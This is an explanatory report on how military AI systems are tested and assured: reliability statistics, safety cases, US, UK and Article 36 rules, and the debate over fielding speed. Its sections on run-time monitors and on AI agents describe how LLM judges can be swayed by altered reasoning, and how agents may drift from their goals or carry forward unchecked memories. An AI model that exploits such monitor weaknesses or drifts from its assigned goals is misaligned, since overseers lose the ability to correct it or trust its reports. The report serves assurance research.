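Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability *p*. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3 ÷ *n*.

To support a claim with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials with no failures. For 99% confidence, they need about 46,000. If the system fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total to support the claim with 95% confidence.

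A system that only just meets the target will probably fail this test. If its true failure rate is exactly one in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its true failure rate must be no higher than about one in 285,000.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a safety system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station as an example. Its assessors set a target of one failure in 1,000 demands for the main system, which relied on software, and a stricter target of one in 10,000 for a simple, hardwired backup.

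A simulator can make such numbers practical. If each trial takes 10 minutes, 30,000 trials take 5,000 hours, or about two days on 100 computers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that sufficient testing of a complete system is feasible if testers can automate the tests or are highly confident that a simulation is realistic. But the 3 ÷ *n* formula bounds the failure rate in the simulator, and someone has to show separately that the simulator resembles the battlefield.

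Testers may also need fewer trials if they have good evidence from elsewhere, such as years of safe use of a similar system. Suppose this evidence makes an assessor 90% confident that a system fails only once in 100,000 trials. The assessor thinks that it otherwise fails once in 1,000, in which case it would have only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials. If the system passes them all, the assessor's confidence rises to 99.4%.

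That result depends heavily on how often a bad system fails. If it fails once in 10,000 trials, it has a 74% chance of passing, and a pass raises the assessor's confidence only to 92%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes conservative Bayesian inference, which addresses this problem by calculating the lowest confidence consistent with what the assessor is willing to state in advance.

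### Why a perfect test record can mislead

The calculation above assumes that the trials are independent, but failures often come in runs. For example, a fog bank can spoil hundreds of consecutive images. Salako and Zhao model this with two numbers, the overall failure rate and the chance that one failure follows another. The table applies their model to 30,000 trials.

| Average length of a run of failures | Chance that a system failing 1 in 10,000 passes every trial | 95% upper bound after passing every trial |
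|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent trials) | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 74% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 97% | 1 in 100 |

If failures come in runs of 100, 30,000 trials provide only about as much information as 300 independent ones. Repeating the same few scenarios has a similar effect, because a system that passes a scenario once will probably pass it again. If the system always passes or always fails a given scenario, repeating it adds no information.

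A perfect test record can even reduce confidence in a system. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the system fails once in 100,000 trials and that the tests are fair. The other 5% is the chance that the system is unreliable but the tests are too easy to reveal it. That chance rises to about 7% after 30,000 passes. After 300,000 passes it is about 51%, because even a very good system should have failed by then.

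Salako and Zhao prove a general version of this result for the worst case, where the assessor makes the most pessimistic assumptions the evidence allows. Their early work suggests that the effect is much smaller if the assessor thinks the software might contain no faults. A tester who has seen no failures should still check that the tests are hard enough and that somebody would have noticed a failure.

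Tests are also weak at measuring errors on rare cases. Suppose one vehicle in 5,000 is an ambulance. A test on 30,000 vehicles will include about six ambulances. Even if the model labels all six correctly, its true error rate on ambulances could still be as high as 39% (the 3 ÷ *n* shortcut is too rough for such a small number). Testers can add more ambulances, but they must then adjust the overall result because ambulances will be overrepresented in the test.

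The mix of test cases has to match real use. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), each test case must come up with the same probability as it would in operation. Engineers can estimate those probabilities for a nuclear power station from decades of records. In a war, the enemy can change the probabilities within a week by covering its launchers with nets or moving them into towns. The earlier test result would then apply only to the old mix of targets.

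Software updates also weaken the result. Strictly, 30,000 trials of one version provide no evidence about the next, because a small correction can introduce a new fault. Researchers have developed ways to use an old version's trials to justify some confidence in a new one, but these typically depend on evidence that the update was an improvement. If developers release a new model every month, they may have to choose between testing each one fully and fielding it quickly.

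### Monitors that hand over control

Testing cannot remove every fault, so engineers sometimes add a run-time monitor. The main system, which may be a neural network, proposes an action, and the monitor checks it against a rule. If the action breaks the rule, control passes to a simpler system that engineers have tested thoroughly or proved correct. For example, an autopilot might choose its own route, but if it heads for a forbidden area, a basic controller turns the aircraft round.

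The monitor has to be more trustworthy than the system it watches. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that if both use the same software to prepare images, that software needs the same level of assurance as the monitor. Otherwise a single fault, such as the preprocessing mismatch described earlier, could cause errors in both.

The backup can keep the system safe indefinitely only from certain situations, which *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls the "high assurance region". An aircraft in a steep dive near the ground may already be outside this region. The monitor therefore has to act early, but if it acts too early it will keep interrupting a system that is working. A monitor that checks once a second and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks will take control needlessly about every 17 minutes.

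Deciding when to switch is difficult, so some researchers have used machine learning for it. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that, in a realistic flight simulator, a learned switching rule consistently outperformed one designed by engineers. The study covered only backups that never return control to the main system. Using a learned rule also brings back the original problem, because engineers then have to assure the rule itself.

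It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a monitor was right to intervene. If a vehicle brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and that the answer depends on their simulation.

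Salako and Muhammad also warn against logs that record failures without their type. In their invented example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would give an error rate of one in 12,500. But if danger arose only 100 times, the monitor missed 2% of the dangers, and anyone relying on that log could not rule out 4%, because all four failures could have been missed dangers. They show mathematically that even deliberately cautious use of such data can make a system look safer than it is.

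A monitor for a vision model can reliably check simple operating conditions, such as whether the drone is too high or the image is too dark. It can also look for unfamiliar inputs. One method in the white paper on certified systems records which patterns of neurons become active during training and raises an alert when a new pattern appears. This may catch a strange image, but it cannot catch every wrong answer, because an ordinary lorry may produce the same pattern as a launcher. Many detectors of unfamiliar images also rely on machine learning, so they can fail in the same ways as the model they monitor.

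A monitor for a language model works best at the point where text becomes an action. It can block any request to move a unit that lacks a commander's authorisation, but it cannot easily detect that a fluent summary has left out a school. Developers sometimes ask a second language model to judge the first, but Richard and colleagues report serious problems with such judges. Rewording the marking instructions can change the verdict even if the meaning stays the same. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues think these judges are better suited to exploration and sorting than to certification.

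A language model also lacks an obvious backup. A drone can fly home, but no simple, proven program can take over writing a campaign plan. The safest fallback is usually to stop and hand the work to a person, who will need time to do it.

### A safety case for a drone that recognises vehicles

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), safety cases have persuaded aviation regulators where detailed rules do not yet exist, as with drones that fly beyond their pilots' sight.

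A hypothetical unarmed drone looks for military vehicles and reports them to an analyst. Its developers want to claim that it labels fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles as military in daylight, over snow-free farmland, from 300 to 600 metres up. They also want to claim that the analyst will catch most of the remaining errors. The case needs five supporting claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
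|---|---|---|
| The software passes on the correct image, label and position | Code review, static analysis, a 100-hour run, and the same images sent through the training and field versions | Another unit's software may change after the test |
| In tests, the model mislabels fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles | No errors on 3,000 different civilian vehicles | The errors may cluster |
| The test vehicles and conditions match those in use | Provenance records, a list of conditions covered, and recent local images | The war may change both |
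| The drone stops reporting outside its permitted conditions | Test flights across each limit of height, light and terrain | A strange vehicle in good light may not trigger the monitor |
| Analysts catch at least 70% of wrong labels within a minute | A trial with real analysts and planted errors | Analysts may be less alert when errors are rare |

The second claim mostly needs careful work, although it looks like the difficult one. The developers have to find 3,000 different vehicles. If they photograph 60 vehicles 50 times each, the cautious assumption is that they have only 60 independent trials, which support an error rate of about 5% at best.

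The third claim is the hardest to support. Suppose a share *s* of the vehicles in use are unlike any in the test. If the error rate is *e* on familiar vehicles and *u* on unfamiliar ones, the overall rate is (1 − *s*)*e* + *su*. If *s* is 10%, *e* is one in 1,000 and *u* is 5%, the overall rate is 0.59%, or about one in 170.

More testing on familiar vehicles would hardly help. If the developers tested ten times as many and showed that *e* was below one in 10,000, the overall rate would still be about one in 200. They need to know *s* and *u*, but they cannot measure errors on vehicles they have no pictures of. For example, refugees may arrive in farm trailers, or the enemy may start using civilian vans.

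The claim about analysts is nearly as hard to support, although developers can at least run a trial with analysts before deployment, which they cannot do with next month's traffic. If the drone carried weapons and fired without waiting for approval, the claim about analysts would no longer be part of the assurance case.

They could make the third claim easier to support by narrowing it to one district for the next 30 days. Each week they could check a sample of the drone's reports against later evidence, and they could withdraw the claim if the mix of vehicles changed. This would make the safety case dynamic, meaning that some of its evidence comes from the system in use.

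Researchers have tried parts of this idea on real types of vehicle. *ACCESS* (2024) builds a dynamic case for an autonomous underwater vehicle, in which software checks the reliability of the sensors during operation. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) calculates confidence in stated properties of an aviation system with a deep vision network while the system is running. A broken sensor can often be detected from its impossible readings, but a wrong vehicle label gives no such sign, so the drone's developers would still need somebody to find out what the vehicle really was.

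### The 2025 proposal on technology readiness

The US Department of Defense has long rated new technology on a scale of technology readiness levels, from 1 (researchers have observed the basic principles) to 9 (the system has worked in real operations). Browne, an Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, argue that the scale suits hardware better than AI. A model can reach level 7 by working as a prototype in an operational environment, then fail on inputs unlike its training data. The levels also don't measure data quality or how well operators are prepared.

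Browne and Bailey propose five extra criteria, each of which a system should meet before full deployment:

- Alignment means that the system's behaviour stays within its commanders' goals, their rules and the law. Testers would look for scenarios in which it breaks a constraint, such as a no-strike zone.
- Justified confidence means that tests across many conditions, including with human operators, support the claimed performance.
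- Governance covers version control, independent review, monitoring after deployment and a way to switch the system off.
- Data readiness means that the training and test data suit the mission, and that developers can obtain new data when conditions change.
- Human readiness means that operators and commanders know how to use the system and where it fails.

A drone trained only on summer images, for example, would score poorly on data readiness for a winter operation. Browne and Bailey would let commanders field a system with a weakness in an emergency, if the commanders knew about it and took precautions. Browne and Bailey want an independent team to do the assessment because developers tend to be optimistic about their own work.

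The proposal is a useful list of what a buyer should ask about, but it does not set a passing score. Browne and Bailey suggest, for example, that a language model that invented facts in 10% of trials would not be ready, but they do not explain how to set the acceptable rate. They call the framework feasible because suitable tools and training programmes already exist, but they report no trial of it on an actual system. Nobody can yet say whether two teams using it would reach the same verdict, or whether systems that passed would fail less often.

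### Testing AI agents in command and control

AI agents are harder to test than vision models because they choose their own steps towards a goal. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing. That August, Richard and colleagues published their paper examining how much confidence current test methods could justify for such systems.

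One study examined 26 public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed about a dozen experts. It then identified eight assumptions about the system under test behind these practices, and concluded that the properties of AI agents weaken all eight.

One assumption is that testers can group similar cases and try one from each group. In the paper's example, an agent proposes two reassignments of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main force an hour before an attack. Both are reassignments, so a tester might put them in the same group and try only the first.

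For most learned models, it is reasonable to assume that test results stay valid until somebody changes the system. Stadelmann and colleagues explain that developers fix a model's parameters before deployment and that it learns nothing further in use. An agent with a memory, however, may carry its own guesses from one watch to the next and treat them as observations. It may then behave differently, but nothing prompts a new test because its software version has not changed.

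A third assumption is that testing the parts shows how the whole system will perform. One agent might produce a workable supply plan and another a sound plan of attack, but the two plans might place the same troops in different locations at the same time. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the conflict.

Richard and colleagues do not conclude that testing is pointless. They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support, for example that an agent is trustworthy for one defined role, or that software checks its most dangerous actions against written rules. They also suggest ways to collect the evidence:

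- Testers can run an agent many times on the same task to learn how much its behaviour normally varies, then look for changes larger than that.
- They can keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed its tests, give it some of the same inputs as the one in service, and compare the results.
- They can change only the contents of an agent's memory to find out whether the memory caused a change in behaviour.

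Normal variation can hide the effect that testers want to measure. Richard and colleagues cite a study of ten recent methods for coordinating agents, in which the reported effects of seven were smaller than the variation from one run to the next.

The paper's argument about memory is persuasive because it follows directly from how these agents work. Its evidence on the size of the problem is much weaker. Richard and colleagues tested no agents. They inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, and interviewed people they knew. Classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the gaps. Many of the methods Richard and colleagues recommend come from preliminary papers, and nobody has validated them in military command.

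### Problems with no validated method

Testers have promising ideas but no proven method for some parts of the task. The first is judging open-ended advice. A tester can check whether a language model used the wrong map or broke a rule. But expert reviewers may disagree about whether its advice to attack on Tuesday was right, and a good outcome would not prove that it was.

There is also no established way to tell a sensible change of plan from a misunderstanding. An agent that moves a task down its list may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the new list can look the same in both cases. Researchers have proposed measures of how far an agent has drifted from its goal, but these are at an early stage and not standardised.

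It is also unclear how much a system can change before its old test results are no longer valid. If testers set the threshold for retesting too low, they will have to repeat tests constantly. If they set it too high, or let the monitor keep adjusting its baseline for normal behaviour, a slow decline may never trigger an alert.

Human supervision of AI agents is the largest gap that Richard and colleagues identify. They left it out of their ten claims, partly because testing it requires experiments with people and partly because nobody can judge whether an operator trusts a system too much without first knowing how reliable the system is. There are no accepted criteria for how much time, awareness or spare attention an operator needs. Until such criteria exist, having an operator present is weak evidence that anyone can stop a mistake.

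When nobody can produce the evidence, Richard and colleagues recommend naming a person responsible for the remaining uncertainty and setting conditions under which permission to use the system expires. For the vehicle-recognition drone, permission might expire after 30 days, or as soon as snow falls.

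## Do defence ministries require enough assurance before they field AI?

The United States requires a lot of evidence before it fields certain autonomous weapons, but much less for software that advises people on what to attack. British policy covers both kinds of system. Neither country's rules nor the international law on new weapons sets a maximum error rate, so it is hard to tell from the rules alone whether a ministry has tested a system enough.

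The table compares the three main sets of rules. The first two are policies that bind each ministry's own staff, and the third is part of a treaty.

| | US Directive 3000.09 | UK JSP 936 | Article 36 legal reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | All AI in defence | New weapons, means and methods of warfare |
| Who signs off | Three senior officials, twice, for some autonomous weapons | Senior officers in each part of the ministry, and more senior people for riskier projects | Each state decides |
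| Evidence | Realistic tests, monitoring, operator training and a legal review | An ethical risk assessment, plus evidence of safety and performance | Whatever the reviewers need to judge lawful use |
| Decision support | Mostly outside | Inside | Disputed |

### US Directive 3000.09

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, contains the US rules. Its definition of a failure includes software coding errors, human error and faulty human–machine interaction, as well as enemy action.

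An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, the approval must come from the under secretaries for policy and for research, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research chief's place. At that second review, the three officials must verify, among other things, that:

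- testers have assessed the weapon's reliability in realistic conditions, including against enemy countermeasures
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in ways nobody intended
- a monitoring system will pick up changes in the operating environment, the data or the way people use the weapon
- trained operators can understand its display and switch its functions on and off
- lawyers have completed a legal review.

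These are sensible requirements. The one on monitoring, for example, addresses distribution shift, which a single test before deployment can miss.

However, the directive requires only "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, and that failures be reduced to "acceptable levels". Officials could accept 300 independent trials without a failure, or insist on 30,000, which would support a claimed failure rate 100 times lower. The directive has the under secretary for research oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it contains none.

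Many weapons are exempt from the two senior reviews. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably be exempt, although Patriot is the system with the best-documented fatal errors. Exempt weapons must still be rigorously tested, but the three senior officials do not have to check the results.

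The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. As written, the waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

The 2023 directive replaced a 2012 version. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it clarified a vague review process with a flowchart and a working group but added no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones, and called for transparent reviews and limits on waivers. Unless the department publishes its reviews, outsiders cannot tell how often officials have refused a weapon or waived the process.

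A new version is overdue. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in September, and the new text was not public late that month, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*. There was still no public sign of it by early December.

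### When does a weapon count as autonomous?

Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous determines whether it needs senior review, and the classification can depend on how people plan to use the weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision to attack. Used that way, it is semi-autonomous. A commander could make it autonomous by changing the operating procedure, without changing the code. The Pentagon's directive forbids this without approval, but the ban can be enforced only if somebody notices the change.

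The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is also imprecise. Such a weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may search for individual tanks. If they may, the software is choosing which vehicles belonged to the original group, and it could choose a similar vehicle that did not.

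### Britain's JSP 936

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It is a joint service publication, the type of document in which the ministry sets rules for its civilian staff and armed forces.

JSP 936 covers all defence AI, from research to disposal, including logistics programs and targeting aids as well as weapons. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for its AI. Project teams have to assess ethical risks, and projects with greater risks need more senior approval. Teams also have to show how they have managed their data, tested their models and prepared the people who will work with the AI.

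JSP 936 avoids the main gap in the US directive because its scope is broad enough that a team cannot escape the rules by arguing that its software only advises. But a rule that covers everything has to be general, so the ministry still has to judge how much testing each project needs. How well it judges depends on whether the responsible officers have the time and expertise to question a project team's claims.

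### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires state parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when they study, develop, acquire or adopt one. Britain is a party. The United States is not, but the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including when the department modifies them.

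Article 36 does not specify who should conduct a review, what evidence they need or whether the state must publish the result. In Britain, military lawyers conduct the reviews. In many other countries, it is unclear whether anyone carries out regular reviews.

Lawyers need test results to review a weapon that uses machine learning, even though a legal review is not a reliability test, because the law forbids weapons that forces cannot direct at a specific military objective. The model described earlier did well in desert and badly in snow. A reviewer who saw only its overall score might approve a weapon based on it for use in any terrain. With separate scores for desert and snow, the reviewer could restrict the weapon to the desert.

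Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software is a "means or method of warfare". One reason to exclude it is that it does not injure anyone by itself. But if a force uses the software to choose most of its targets, the software is arguably part of its method of attack. A state that excludes such software can field it without any review under Article 36.

A new treaty could require AI weapons to be reliable, but recent negotiations moved away from such a requirement. In September 2026 a United Nations group in Geneva finished a draft text on autonomous weapons. The Washington Post reported, citing anonymous sources, that US and Russian diplomats had led late changes to it. According to Segye Ilbo's account of that report, the changes removed requirements that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way and that a person review targets selected by AI before an attack.

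Human Rights Watch, which followed the talks, also said that the text no longer referred to reliability and predictability, according to Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*. The final text still recognises that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with the law of armed conflict. It is not binding, and states were due to discuss in November whether to negotiate a treaty.

### The gap for decision-support systems in US rules

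Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that are not weapons, or to unarmed vehicles, so it would not cover the surveillance drone in Puscas's border scenario. On the most natural reading, it would not cover the Maven Smart System either, although Maven helped US forces strike thousands of targets in Iran.

The usual reason for this gap is that a person still chooses the target, but that person may lack the time or information to disagree with the software. An autonomous gun that protects a convoy from drones may fire a few times a year, whereas a targeting system may influence hundreds of attacks in a day. The amount of testing should depend partly on how much harm a system's errors could do, and whether the system is a weapon or only gives advice is a poor guide to that.

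The gap may also widen. In its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Just Security points out that it is unclear how the directive's definitions would apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps.

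Trump's June memorandum covers decision-support systems. It requires all national-security AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. It also gave the Pentagon and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard test methods. But it names no official who must approve a decision-support system before use, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. The standard test methods could make up for much of this if they state what evidence each type of system needs.

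### Staff and practice at the Pentagon

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from about 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Hegseth said the cut would remove duplicated work and save about $300 million a year.

This office independently checks weapon tests, most of which the armed services run themselves, so halving its staff does not halve the number of tests. Under Directive 3000.09, it approves test plans for major programmes, judges whether the tests were realistic and sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service. With half the staff, it must examine fewer programmes or examine each less closely, unless much of the earlier work really was duplicated.

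In a rare survey of practice published on 14 October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about six principles for responsible AI that the department set out in 2021. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most had taken at least initial steps to follow them. But four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

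Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because a developer who has not planned to collect data from the field may find it hard to add that ability later.

The department's AI ethical principles also have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that they are in a memo, not a department instruction. Directive 3000.09 makes them, including a commitment to minimise unintended bias, part of the approval process for weapons, but other AI tools do not go through that process. The office that helps staff apply the principles was authorised to hire 10 people but had only three by February 2026, and GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to hire more.

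### Does the US software acquisition route suit AI?

Much military AI reaches users through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of purchasing rules that lets programmes deliver software in frequent small releases. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether these rules give programme offices enough guidance to buy AI. They invented two programmes, one for AI and one for conventional software, and traced both through the planning phase. They checked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no direction at each step where staff had to write a document or make a decision.

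The pathway worked well for frequent delivery and cybersecurity. It gave weak or no guidance on managing training data, tracing which version of a model produced a result, deciding when to retrain and dealing with declining performance. Some guidance on these subjects exists in other Pentagon documents, but staff have to find it and decide for themselves how to apply it. One office buying a detector might therefore require provenance records in the contract, while another buying a similar detector receives a finished model with no way to find out what images it was trained on.

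Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the existing pathway instead of creating a separate one. Their study is good evidence of what the documents contain, but it does not show what programme teams do in practice. An experienced team might ask for the right data without being told to, while an inexperienced one might ignore the instruction.

The Pentagon has tightened its rules for code written with AI. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats such code as unverified until people have checked it, and requires human approval for changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, which would help investigators after an accident. These rules address faults in code, but would not reveal gaps in training data, such as a detector trained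 on data that included no snow.

Defence ministries can also obtain evidence through contracts. In October the Pentagon issued templates that require suppliers of language models to document how they meet the administration's principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Buyers could use similar clauses to demand error rates for each type of terrain. In March, SIPRI presented a report on the subject, *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), alongside the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

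### The argument for speed

US policy in 2026 strongly favours speed. In January the Pentagon's AI strategy called for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force" and told officials to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI. In September Hegseth announced plans for a command for autonomous warfare. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating.

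Officials make two main arguments. One is that delay costs lives, because troops without a new defence remain exposed to the threat it was meant to stop. Hegseth applied this argument to weapons that shoot down drones in a memo of 28 September. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need, and officials can give temporary approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. (Hegseth had issued a corrected copy by 10 November, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).)

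Parts of this memo would save time without making systems much less safe. If one service has already reviewed a system for the same use, a second review may add nothing. The memo also leaves the rules for operating these weapons unchanged, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reproduces the department's announcement. But an official who refuses a request must send a written explanation to a central task force. The announcement includes no similar requirement for approvals, so an official with doubts may find it easier to approve a request than to refuse it.

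The other argument, which Colonel Helfrich made after the YFQ-42A crash, is that early use finds faults sooner. Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* also reports that an exercise with a rival company's drone went ahead in the same week, so having two suppliers made the accident less disruptive. However, Helfrich's argument supports bold testing, not fielding an untested system.

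### The argument for waiting

Critics reply that by fielding a system before testing it properly, a ministry exposes soldiers and civilians to risks that testers should have taken. The soldiers and civilians have not agreed to this, and foreign civilians have no say in the decision.

A fault also does more damage once many units have the software. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses and is used 10 times a day. Ten prototypes would produce one failure every 10 days on average. If engineers needed six weeks to correct the fault, about four more failures would occur before they finished. A thousand fielded systems would reveal the fault on the first day but produce about 420 failures in the same six weeks, unless commanders stopped using them.

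Early fielding reveals faults only if somebody can see them. An aircraft crash is obvious, but if a targeting system labels a civilian lorry as a launcher, the lorry may be a burnt wreck before anyone can check. If nobody investigates, the developers may record the strike as a success. The claim that use exposes faults therefore holds better for vehicles than for target recognition, where errors can do the most harm to civilians.

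The two sides could be right about different systems. Further testing of a defensive weapon saves lives overall if the probability that it prevents a fatal fault, multiplied by the number of people the fault would kill, is greater than the number of lives the weapon would have saved during the delay. Suppose the weapon would save one life a month, and three more months of testing would have a 10% chance of preventing such a fault. If the fault would bring down a helicopter with 10 people aboard, testing would save one life on average and the delay would lose three, so the force should field the weapon now. If a targeting system offered the same monthly benefit but its fault could destroy a school with 150 people inside, the same testing would save 15 lives on average and the delay would still lose three.

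These numbers are invented, and a ministry rarely knows *q* before it has done the tests. But anyone who claims that delay is the greater risk should at least estimate both risks. A general instruction to move faster applies equally to a gun that shoots down small drones and to software that helps choose buildings to bomb.

Some ways of fielding AI faster also make independent checks harder. A Senate committee's defence bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems that could run its own operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Its testers would know the technology well, and the existing services already test their own weapons. But the testers' commander would also be responsible for fielding drones quickly, so a strong outside test office would be especially useful.

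### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, disagreed publicly about using those models in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that using them this way would endanger US troops and civilians. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

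The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose. Officials said they did not intend to use AI in weapons without human involvement. They also argued that the military, rather than a supplier, should decide how to use a system, within the limits of the law and its own policies.

Amodei was making a claim about the technology, while the Pentagon was mainly arguing about who should judge it. The Pentagon's position can hold even if the models are not reliable enough today, because its own reviewers could reject a weapon that used one. How well this works depends on the quality of those reviews.

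Neither side published failure rates for a weapon controlled by a language model. Language models gave inconsistent advice in simulated crises, which supports Amodei's caution, but those experiments did not test whether a model could recognise a tank or stop when ordered. The best evidence would combine the developer's knowledge of how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail with military tests of the complete weapon in realistic conditions.

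The June memorandum gave the government more power in such disputes. It directs officials to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of these policies is that no company should be able to prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. CFR, a US foreign-policy think tank, reports that observers largely see this as a response to the Anthropic dispute. Officials can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for testing. The rule protects forces from losing a system during an operation, but it could discourage companies from refusing uses they consider unsafe.
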